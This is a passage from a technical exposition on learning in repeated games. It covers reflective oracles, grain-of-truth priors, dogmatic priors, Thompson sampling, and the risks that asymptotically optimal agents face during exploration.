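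One reply to Foster and Young is that they ask players to predict too much. A player who doesn't know his opponent's exact payoffs can't tell which action those payoffs favour, so a choice that is certain to the opponent looks random to him. In a suitable equilibrium, his forecasts are correct on average over all the opponents he might face. According to *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, paradoxes such as Nachbar's also disappear if we look for an equilibrium in beliefs rather than in the players' true strategies. Foster and Young accept that forecasts can be right on average, but point out that those forecasts are still wrong about almost every individual opponent.

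Their result also depends on the continuous distribution of payoffs and on exact optimality. *Belief Learning* explains that if the actual payoffs had positive prior probability, accurate forecasts of average play would eventually become accurate forecasts of the actual opponent. If players randomise when two actions are nearly equally good, they no longer need to be exactly indifferent. Noguchi's convergence result relies on this kind of approximate optimality.

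Another proposal, from *fixed points in mortal population games*, is to change the form of the beliefs by using infra-Bayesianism. This generalisation of Bayesian reasoning lets a player use models that leave some features of his environment unspecified.

Players can also reach an equilibrium without satisfying all of Nachbar's conditions. The cyclists keep left forever, but their beliefs violate consistency because each cyclist would change sides after enough collisions and so has no fixed probability of keeping left.

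Norman replies to Nachbar that players need only learn to predict optimal play. For the cyclists, the evil twin is the strategy of always picking the opposite side, which causes a collision every morning. The collisions hurt the rider who uses it as much as the other cyclist, so there is good reason to think he won't use it. With this weaker form of learnability, Norman finds that consistent beliefs are possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Matching pennies is harder because the evil twin wins every round, so player 2 would be glad to use it.

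## How do reflective oracles make such beliefs possible?

Suppose both players of matching pennies are computer programs, and each has the other's code. Player 1's program could look for its best response by running player 2's program. But if player 2's program used the same method, it would run player 1's, which would run player 2's again, and neither would ever choose heads or tails. Each program needs a way to predict the other without running it.

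In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) let the programs consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The best-known kind of oracle, a halting oracle, tells whether a given program ever finishes. It would not be enough here, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult a halting oracle themselves.

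### Queries and consistent answers

A query consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may send queries to the oracle. Suppose for now that T always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every such query:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes for certain.
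- If T outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is no for certain.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be yes or no, with any probability.

If a program sends the same query twice, the two answers are independent. The rules refer to what T does when it uses this same oracle, so we can use them only to check whether a set of answers is consistent, not to find a consistent set.

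The hardest test is a program written to contradict the oracle. By a standard result of computer science, a program can obtain its own code, so it can query the oracle about itself. Suppose the program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability z, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − z.

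| z | probability that the program outputs 1 | answer the rules require | consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | above 1/2 | yes for certain, so z = 1 | no |
| above 1/2 | below 1/2 | no for certain, so z = 0 | no |
| exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | either, with any probability | yes |

The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss. If the program's threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

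Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all queries at once. They start from any table of answers, work out how every program would behave with that table, and revise the answers according to the three rules. A table that this revision can leave unchanged is a reflective oracle. For the program above, the revised value of z is 1 if the old value is below 1/2, and 0 if it is above. At exactly 1/2 the rules allow any value, so z can stay at 1/2. If the rules required 0 or 1 there, no value of z could stay unchanged. An extension of the fixed-point theorem behind Nash's existence proof guarantees an unchanged table for infinitely many queries together.

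### Programs that never finish

Some programs run forever without giving an output. Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. A reflective oracle must say yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8, Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff q. The oracle says yes below q and no above it, and may randomise only at q.

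If q is 0.6, the oracle treats T as if it output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. This in effect splits the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, adding 0.1 to one and 0.2 to the other. With more than two possible outputs, each has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1.

Another program can find q without running T. It first queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the range that contains q, so ten queries locate q to within about 0.001. If a query uses p = q exactly, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q.

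With a reflective oracle, every program yields a strategy. If the program already chooses an action with total probability 1 after each history, the oracle changes nothing. Otherwise, the oracle assigns the missing probability to actions. A computer can therefore list all of these strategies by listing all programs. These strategies, called *oracle-computable*, include every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out.

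The argument that defeated earlier lists no longer works, because the oracle can randomize its answers. Let D be the strategy that, in round n, queries the oracle on whether the nth strategy on the list would now show heads with probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. D is itself on the list, say as number k. In round k, D's query is about D itself. The oracle answers with a fair coin toss, so D shows heads with probability 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

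### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose a program with access to the oracle can approximate the percept probabilities of a player's environment, whether known or believed, as closely as it likes. The player can then approximate the value of each action too, because rewards in the distant future have little weight. But approximation cannot show that two actions are equally good, since values that agree to ten digits may still differ in the eleventh. A player who keeps calculating until he knows which value is larger will never act if they are equal.

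Fallenstein and colleagues solve this by turning the comparison into a probability. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

[V(a) − V(b) + 1] / 2

If the two actions have values 0.62 and 0.58, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.52. The player then makes a single query to the oracle, asking whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle is certain to answer yes, so he takes action a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer yes or no. Either answer is fine because the actions are equally good. With more than two actions, he compares the first two, then the better of them with the third, and so on.

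The program only needs approximations of 0.52. It can draw a random number between 0 and 1 one digit at a time, while improving its approximation of 0.52, and stop as soon as it is clear which is larger. If the random number begins with 0.3, a rough approximation is enough. The program would run forever only if the random number were exactly 0.52, which has probability zero.

The same method works in matching pennies. Let r be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and s the probability that player 2 does. For player 1, heads is worth s and tails is worth 1 − s, so his program outputs 1 with probability s. Player 2 wants the sides to differ, so player 2's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

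The oracle's answers are consistent only if r and s are both 1/2, for the same reason that the game's only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. These coin tosses come from the oracle's random answers, and neither player decides to randomise.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that players who choose this way in a single round play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries are consistent. Each player's program treats the other players only as part of his environment.

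### Mutually optimal strategies in long games

Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to games of any length with private observations. They first show that an algorithm can combine the code for a computable game and the other players' oracle-computable strategies into a program for player i's subjective environment σ_i. A second algorithm uses the queries just described to turn that program into an optimal strategy.

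This gives a best response to known strategies. For an equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response to strategies that are themselves best responses. Since a program can obtain its own code, each player's program can do the following:

1. Take the code of the game and of all the players' programs.
2. Write a program for its player's subjective environment.
3. Write the program that compares two actions in that environment.
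4. Query the oracle about it and act on the answer.

The definition is circular because each player's program refers to the other players' programs. But a program can query the oracle about another program without running it, so every step finishes. Each resulting strategy is optimal against the others.

Leike and colleagues had already stated this result in 2016. They note that the equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, which means the strategies remain optimal even after histories that the equilibrium never produces. In a game with perfect monitoring, this excludes threats that no player would want to carry out, which an ordinary Nash equilibrium allows.

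These players are informed, however. Each has everyone's code from the start, so no one has anything to learn.

### A prior that includes the best responses to it

A learning player who knows the game needs beliefs about the others' strategies. He can give the kth strategy on the list a weight w_k, such as 1/2^k, and combine the strategies into one, the *mixture*, using the formula for a lottery over strategies.

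A program can approximate each strategy's probabilities by querying the oracle. It can leave out the strategies after the twentieth, which have a total weight of less than one in a million, and include more of them when it needs more accuracy. The mixture is therefore oracle-computable, so it is on the list of strategies it mixes.

From here the solution takes three steps.

1. Player i believes that each opponent follows the mixture. Joining it with the known game gives a believed environment ξ_i that is oracle-computable.
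2. He can therefore find an optimal strategy for ξ_i with the oracle's help, so this strategy is on the list.
3. Every other player's mixture gives positive weight to every strategy on the list, including this one.

If a program with the oracle can express a player's beliefs, a program with the oracle can also respond to them optimally. The class of such programs is therefore closed under best responses, unlike the small class in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where adding tit for tat produced best responses outside the class.

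The players' priors therefore satisfy absolute continuity, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues conclude in Theorem 21 that Bayes-optimal players of a computable repeated game with perfect monitoring eventually play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with very impatient players, play approaches fair coin-tossing.

The theorem covers only Bayes-optimal players who let the oracle break their ties. A player who always shows heads when he is exactly indifferent also plays optimally, but to follow this rule he must recognise exact ties, which a program generally can't do even with the oracle. His strategy may therefore not be on the list, and the other players may give it no weight.

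The choice of weights affects how long learning may take. With weights of 1/2^k, the bound on forecasting errors allows about 35 × k rounds with an error above 0.1 against an opponent who uses strategy number k. If strategies are numbered in order of program length, a program of 1,000 binary digits can have a number around 2^1000, which makes the bound too large to be useful. A prior that gives such a program a weight of about 2^(−1000) lowers the bound to about 35,000 rounds.

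If a prior weights each strategy by the length of its shortest program, a computer can approximate the weights only from below, because a shorter program for the same strategy may always turn up later. The weights also add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that assigns each action as much probability as the weights support and otherwise runs forever, and the oracle assigns the remaining probability. To update its beliefs, the program needs the probabilities that its completed version gave to earlier actions, which it gets by querying the oracle about itself. The result may not be an exact weighted average, but it still gives every history at least w_k times the probability that strategy k gives it, which is enough for the convergence theorem to apply.

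### What the later paper corrects

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that their construction immediately gives convergence for Bayesian players of a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, judge that it didn't formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. Leike and colleagues built a class of environments and suggested that the conditions could be met, but they didn't construct the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires or prove that the mixture belongs to it.

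The 2016 paper also says that every player must know that all the others are Bayesian, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't require this. A player who thinks his opponents are probably following simple mechanical rules will still learn to predict their play, provided he gives their actual strategies some prior probability.

Other changes are technical. The earlier paper worked with two actions and binary codes, while the later one handles any finite sets of actions and percepts, which can differ between players. The later paper also no longer describes some probabilities as approximable from below "with oracle access", because this may not hold when the oracle's answers are random.

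### How the construction escapes the impossibility results

Nachbar proved that learnability, caution, symmetry, purity and consistency cannot all hold in games like matching pennies. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle-computable strategies satisfy every condition except purity. The mixture makes them learnable. Symmetry holds because relabelling the actions of a strategy on the list gives another strategy on it, and consistency holds because the list also contains the best responses.

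Purity requires that every randomising strategy have a version that never randomises and takes only actions the original might take. The strategy D, which does the opposite of the nth strategy in round n, has no such version. If the mth strategy on the list never randomises, D is certain to do the opposite in round m, so the mth strategy takes an action to which D gives probability zero.

This breaks the first step of Nachbar's proof, which replaces a randomising best response with a deterministic one. A deterministic best response always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically not oracle-computable. The evil twin of a randomising strategy is also less of a threat. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, his twin does too, and each wins half the time.

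Foster and Young proved that small random changes in payoffs make exact indifference almost impossible. Yet players who approach fair coin-tossing in Theorem 21 must be exactly indifferent.

Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why the results don't conflict. First, their class is countable and each member has positive weight, whereas Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range. Second, the oracle can create exact ties. The mixture contains many programs that sometimes run forever, and how the oracle completes them affects the players' forecasts, so it can shift a forecast to the point where two actions have exactly equal value.

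The first reason limits the result more than it answers the theorem. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never numbers a program can calculate, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. Wyeth and colleagues show that any strategy is computable with *some* reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output to a program that never finishes and so can store any sequence of digits. An oracle could store a player's payoffs in the same way, but no single oracle covers all possible payoffs, so someone would have to choose the oracle to suit payoffs that are supposed to be private.

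### Approximating an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. If one could, the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts could compute them too and act against them without randomising, which would leave no consistent answer. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, although there may be no way to tell how close the current one is.

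Their program searches through tables of answers to more and more queries:

1. At stage k, it considers the first k queries on a list of all queries, and assigns each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 1/2^k.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for at most k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether their outputs contradict the table.
3. If the table passes, the search moves to stage k + 1, where it adds a query and adjusts the earlier answers by at most 1/2^(k+1). If no such extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

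The search never runs out of tables, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. So the first k answers eventually stop being replaced and are only refined after that. The limit is a reflective oracle.

For the program that does the opposite, a short run rules out no values of z, because the program may not have produced an output yet. Once k is large enough for it to finish, only values of z within about 1/2^k of 1/2 remain possible, which at stage 10 would mean within about 0.001.

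As a practical method, the search has serious drawbacks. Stage 10 alone has about 10³⁰ possible tables, and they cover only ten queries. Nobody watching the search can know whether it will later discard the current table. An approximate oracle also doesn't guarantee approximately optimal play by any given round. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they think practical approaches could be derived from it.

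Some restricted oracles are easier to calculate. Suppose the oracle only has to answer a finite set of n queries, and each program they ask about makes at most B queries, all from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers. For the program that does the opposite, the game has three players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can serve as the oracle for these queries. But a player whose prior covers all programs needs answers about infinitely many programs, so this method doesn't give that player's strategy.

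Limit-computability also shows that a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Suppose a program could use any reflective oracle to determine which programs halt. It could then compute the limit-computable oracle's answers to any accuracy, including the answer to a query about itself, and do the opposite with certainty, which brings back the contradiction.

### Whose oracle?

All players in these theorems consult the same reflective oracle, but many such oracles exist. Suppose the two cyclists on the narrow path know each other's code and choose their sides by querying an oracle. Each asks whether the other keeps left with probability above 1/2. Without contradiction, the oracle can answer yes to both, answer no to both, or toss a fair coin for each. These answers correspond to the three equilibria of the game, in which both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random.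 Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a single-round game with two actions per player and fractional payoffs comes from some reflective oracle in this way.

If one cyclist uses an oracle that answers yes and the other uses one that answers no, the first keeps left, the second keeps right, and they collide, even though each has responded optimally to his own oracle's answer about the other. Sharing an oracle therefore partly determines which equilibrium is chosen, in advance, for every game that a program can describe.

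The convergence theorem for learning players also depends on a shared oracle, even though these players don't have each other's code and could correct their forecasts after a collision. If their oracles differ, a strategy that one player computes with his oracle may not be computable with another's, and the other player could then give it probability zero. Every ordinary computable strategy is computable with any reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other strategies are computable with all of them.

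Approximation doesn't remove the problem. If two engineers ran the search above but tried the tables in different orders, they could find different oracles. They would have to agree on the order, and a player can't work out by his own reasoning which order the others use.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and concede that it is hard to justify for players in the real world. But they argue that a single player who predicts his own future actions can sensibly use one oracle for himself and his environment, and that the environment need not use an oracle at all. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles to give a grain of truth to players who predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

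This is a real limitation, but it differs from assuming an equilibrium at the start. The learning players in Theorem 21 don't know one another's payoffs, priors or programs, and they can weight the possible strategies differently. They do share a way of resolving circular questions. The theorem shows that mutually consistent beliefs over a very large class are possible, but it doesn't explain how separate players would come to hold them.

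### Incomplete models and mortal players

Two rival proposals try to do without the shared device. The first lets a player use *incomplete models*, as in infra-Bayesianism. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions. For example, it may contain every distribution in which the second of two coins shows the opposite side to the first, whatever the probability that the first lands heads. A player who can't simulate an equally powerful opponent might still notice such regularities in the opponent's behaviour.

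Because an incomplete model doesn't determine expected rewards, the player needs another rule for choosing. One candidate is *minimax regret*. His regret is the difference between the best reward he could have expected and the reward his strategy gives him, and he picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If he knows nothing about his opponent in a single round of matching pennies, showing heads and showing tails each have a largest regret of 1. Tossing a fair coin reduces his largest regret to 1/2. He may therefore have a positive reason to randomise, unlike a Bayes-optimal player.

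In longer games, a player who reapplies this rule after each observation may abandon the plan that minimised his regret at the start, so he has to fix the whole plan in advance. The proposal also began as a research plan, and convergence to equilibrium was hoped for but not proved.

The second proposal replaces the fixed opponents with large populations. In each round, one randomly chosen player from each population plays a single-round game. Each player then dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with no memories takes his place. With γ = 0.99, about half of the players have seen fewer than 69 rounds. The populations are so large that no individual's choices noticeably affect what others will later face.

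For any learning rules, there is a steady state in which the mix of memories in each population stays the same. Every player then meets opponents whose actions are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which he can learn by counting how often each action occurs. If the players' rules converge to a best response under these conditions, average play in the steady state approaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game as players' lives grow longer. The existence proof doesn't show that populations starting elsewhere would reach a steady state. The setting also leaves out much of what makes repeated games interesting. For example, grim trigger is useless to a player who will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again.

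## What happens when the players do not know the game?

The convergence theorem for Bayes-optimal players who share a reflective oracle applies to a repeated game that every player knows, with perfect monitoring. But a builder who has just moved to town may not know how the client picks a winner, or even that he has rivals. Wyeth and colleagues therefore give each player a prior over whole environments, covering every one that a program with access to the oracle can produce. If the game is computable and the other players use oracle-computable strategies, each player's subjective environment is one of these.

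The players' beliefs then have a grain of truth, and each player still learns to predict the results of the actions he takes. But in an unknown game, this does not guarantee that Bayes-optimal players approach an equilibrium.

### A prior that punishes every departure

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct, for almost any strategy, a prior that makes a player stick to it. They start with a computable strategy π that never randomises and an ordinary broad mixture of environments, ξ. They then add an environment they call hell, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the player follows π, but gives zero reward forever from the first round in which he departs from it. The *dogmatic prior* gives hell the weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ the weight ε/(1 + ε), for some small ε.

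With ε = 0.1, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π is worth at most

10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.09

Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it, because hell and ξ give π the same value. As long as that value is above 0.1, following π is the only optimal choice.

Everything the player sees while following π is equally likely under hell and under ξ, so he never gathers evidence against hell. By Bayes' rule, the odds stay at 10 to 1 however long he follows π. Only departing from π could change them, and he expects to lose almost everything if he departs. He gives up π only if he comes to expect so little from following it that he has little to lose.

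A dogmatic prior can keep a player to a very poor strategy even though it gives positive weight to every environment in the class, including the actual one. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a player earns 1 for each binary digit he predicts correctly, but such a prior keeps him to a strategy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing. If the game has a last round, then for every strategy that never randomises, some prior makes it the only Bayes-optimal one.

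Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. Less extreme beliefs can also stop a player from exploring, as with the player who stays out of the market. In ergodic Markov decision processes, however, the player sees the current state and can always reach any other state. Bayes-optimal play there approaches the best attainable performance if he also looks further and further ahead as time passes.

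### Two players who never try

Leike and colleagues apply the dogmatic prior to matching pennies, with α and β as the two sides of the coin. Neither player knows the rules or that he has an opponent. Each chooses α or β and sees only his own reward. Player 1's prior makes him expect punishment if he departs from repeating α, α, β, and player 2's makes him expect punishment if he ever plays β.

| round of the cycle | player 1 | player 2 | player 1's reward | player 2's reward |
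|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | α | α | 1 | 0 |
| second | α | α | 1 | 0 |
| third | β | α | 0 | 1 |
| **average** | | | **2/3** | **1/3** |

Player 1 could win every round by always playing α, and player 2 could win every round by repeating β, β, α, but neither ever tries. With γ = 0.9, player 2's strategy is worth between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on the point in the cycle, and player 1's is worth between 0.63 and 0.70. Both players learn to predict these values correctly, and both values are well above what they expect from deviating. Their estimates may be lower early in the game, but if ε is small enough, both players still follow their strategies from the start.

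Their play never approaches a Nash equilibrium, although both players are Bayes-optimal and both priors have a grain of truth. Knowing the rules would prevent this, because a player who knew he was playing matching pennies could toss a fair coin every round and expect a payoff of 1/2 whatever his opponent did. He therefore could not believe that he would be punished with a payoff of zero forever.

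### Asymptotic optimality

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually play optimally in every computable environment, but this is false for some priors. We therefore need a standard that a strategy can meet only by learning enough about its environment, whatever the player's prior.

A strategy π is *asymptotically optimal in mean* for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class,

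expectation of [V*(h) − V^π(h)] → 0 as the number of rounds grows

Here h is the player's history so far, V*(h) is the best value attainable from then on, and V^π(h) is the value of continuing with π. The strategy may still make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they become ever less likely. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to shrink to zero with probability 1, while *weak* asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over all rounds so far.

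All three versions compare the player with someone who takes over in his current position. A player who has defected against grim trigger can no longer earn more than 1 per round, so he meets the standard by defecting forever.

### Thompson sampling

A Bayes-optimal player averages over all the environments he considers possible. A player who uses *Thompson sampling*, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown merit, acts on one of them at a time:

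1. He draws one environment at random, using his current posterior probabilities.
2. He follows an optimal strategy for that environment over a stretch of rounds.
3. He updates his beliefs on everything he saw, and draws again.

The length of a stretch depends on the *effective horizon*, the smallest number of rounds k after which at most a fraction ε of the discount weight remaining at round t is left (Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) ≤ ε). Under geometric discounting, this ratio is γᵏ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1/2, the horizon is seven rounds, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

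| fraction of the weight left over | effective horizon for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 rounds |
| 1/10 | 22 rounds |
| 1/100 | 44 rounds |
| 1/1,000 | 66 rounds |

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) let the fraction shrink towards zero as the game goes on, so the stretches get longer.

If the builder thinks that his rival bids 83 with 95 per cent probability and 88 with 5 per cent, a Bayes-optimal builder bids 80 forever. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws 88 about once in twenty draws and then bids 85. If that bid wins, he knows that the rival bids 88, and he earns 10 a week from then on. If he draws once every seven weeks, he first bids 85 after about two and a half years on average.

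Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. In one draw out of eleven, the player draws from ξ instead of hell. Eventually he draws an environment in which departing from π earns more reward, and he departs. If player 1 plays α in the third round of the cycle, he wins, and that single reward reduces the probability of hell to zero.

### Why this explores enough

Occasional random actions would not be enough, because some plans pay off only after many correct steps. A particular sequence of 20 choices between α and β comes up by chance about once in a million attempts. A Thompson sampler who draws an environment in which such a plan works carries it out in full if the stretch is long enough. The stretches have to lengthen because any fixed length would cut off plans that take longer to pay off.

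Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments. Let μ be the actual environment.

1. The posterior eventually almost stops moving. Nearly all of it then rests on finitely many environments, including μ, each of which keeps a probability of at least some w > 0.
2. The surviving environments make nearly the same predictions about the player's actual play. Otherwise the evidence would separate them.
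3. His actual play includes the optimal strategy of each survivor, since he draws each with probability at least w. He draws the same one twice in a row with probability at least w², which covers horizons that run on into the next stretch. The survivors must therefore also agree about the results of one another's optimal strategies. If w is 0.2, for example, a disagreement of 0.1 about one of these strategies would show up as a disagreement of at least 0.004 about his actual play.
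4. Suppose he draws the survivor ρ. Write V_μ(π_ρ) for the value in μ of the strategy that is optimal for ρ. Then

V_μ(π_μ) ≈ V_ρ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) ≈ V_μ(π_ρ)

The two approximations come from the third step, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal for ρ. So his strategy is nearly as good in the actual environment as the best strategy.

The player does not need to identify μ if the environments he still considers possible agree on every strategy he has reason to try.

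Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In a counterexample by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, a player can keep earning a reward of 1/2 or make a two-step detour that might lead to something better. The detour never does, but no number of failures rules out that it will later, so he occasionally draws an environment in which it does. After the first step he would do best to turn back, but he completes the detour because he keeps following the best strategy for the environment he drew. With γ = 0.9, he loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

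In 2016, it was an open question whether any strategy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in such general environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is, provided the player's effective horizon stays bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

### Convergence to equilibrium

Suppose every player of a computable game uses an oracle-computable strategy that is asymptotically optimal in mean for the class of oracle-computable environments. Then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. Leike and colleagues stated this theorem in their paper on the grain of truth, and Wyeth and colleagues prove it again.

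In the proof, each player i faces a single subjective environment σ_i. This environment is in the class, so his expected gap shrinks to zero. The gap is never negative, so a small expected gap makes a large gap unlikely. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability that the gap is 0.1 or more is at most 0.01. With three builders, the probability that any of them has a gap that large is at most 0.03. The probability that the strategies together form an ε-Nash equilibrium therefore tends to 1.

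To apply this to Thompson samplers, Wyeth and colleagues have to show that the samplers' strategy is oracle-computable. Otherwise, a player facing one might be in an environment outside the class. In each round, their program averages over the environments it could have drawn at the start of the stretch, giving more weight to those whose optimal strategies fit the actions it has taken since. The effect is the same as if it had stored the environment it drew, much as in Kuhn's theorem.

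| | known game | unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| players | Bayes-optimal | asymptotically optimal, such as Thompson samplers |
| type of game | repeated, with perfect monitoring | any computable game, including games with private observations |
| uncertain about | the others' strategies | the whole environment |
| result | with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | the probability that the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium tends to 1 |

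The theorem covers the builders' auction, in which nobody sees the others' bids. It also rules out outcomes like the one in matching pennies, where the value of player 2's strategy is always at least 0.63 below the best attainable. For two Thompson samplers, the probability of being that far from equilibrium shrinks to zero.

### Limits of the theorem

The players can learn only about situations they reach, so their strategies, unlike those of players who know the game, may include bad responses to moves that nobody makes. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable.

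The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a player can't work out how many rounds it will take before he is probably playing an ε-best response. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think a general rate is unlikely to exist for such large classes. Unlike the theorem for known games, this one allows occasional lapses at any stage.

Thompson sampling also needs a *normalised* prior, one whose weights add up to exactly 1. If they add up to 0.8, one draw in five produces no environment and leaves the player with no strategy to follow. Priors based on the length of the shortest program have this problem. The oracle can complete the mixture as a whole, which is enough for a Bayes-optimal player, but a Thompson sampler needs the separate weights. Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether those weights would add up to 1 if the oracle completed each one.

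### Exploration and irreversible loss

A player can act optimally from its current position and still do badly, because its earlier moves may have ruined that position. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal player has no incentive to avoid traps and even has to explore them, in case they contain hidden treasure.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this warning into a theorem. They assume that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal player will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is his own destruction, he ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy himself, which they call incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically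 optimal players, which they say include those using Thompson sampling.

Their proof shows that an asymptotically optimal player has to try everything again and again. However often something has failed, some computable environment matches all his experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. A player who stopped trying would do badly in that environment, so he would not be asymptotically optimal. If each attempt has even a 1 per cent chance of destroying him, he has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts.

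The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 2 follows grim trigger and player 1 has some probability p of never defecting. A second environment is identical until player 1 defects, and then gives him the maximum reward forever. He can't tell the two apart while he cooperates, so he also has probability p of cooperating forever in the second environment. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, cooperating forever is worth 3/4 there and defecting is worth 1. The expected gap between the optimal value and the value he gets therefore never falls below p/4, so p must be zero if he is asymptotically optimal.

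Every asymptotically optimal player therefore eventually defects against grim trigger, and earns at most 1 per round afterwards instead of 3. But the Bayes-optimal player who thought he faced either grim trigger or constant defection would cooperate forever after a cooperative first round.

Cohen and colleagues also defend a Bayesian who stops exploring. In their example, a safe action always pays 1/2, while a risky one pays 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on. The player assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and γ is 0.9. Trying the risky action in the first round is worth about 0.59, more than the 0.5 from always playing safe. If he tries it around round 100 and gets 0, his probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so he stops.

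One way to handle the risks of exploration is to leave it to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also leaves exploration to mentors, and its player is a pessimistic Bayesian who never starts exploring on his own. He avoids irrecoverable states as long as his mentors do. But matching a mentor is a weaker guarantee than approaching a best response, so players who each match a mentor need not approach an equilibrium.

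*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner who has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. This option doesn't help if every situation is too unlike anything the learner has seen before, because the learner then has no safe way to explore and can't find out where acting would be beneficial.

Another response is to avoid using a single prior for the danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this with a two-armed slot machine whose better-paying arm may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent guards against the worst case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. Bayesian agents that wrongly considered the world mostly safe kept pulling the trapped arm and often suffered catastrophe, whether they used Thompson sampling or chose the arm that looked best. When the world was mostly safe,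 the infra-Bayesian agent lost substantially more reward than the Bayesian agents did.

The objection is weaker where mistakes can be repaired. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if a player who switches to the optimal strategy late loses almost nothing compared with one who followed it from the start. A game against grim trigger isn't recoverable, but in environments that are, and under mild conditions on the discount, a Thompson sampler's average reward per round approaches that of the best strategy.

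### Is Thompson sampling still Bayes-optimal play?

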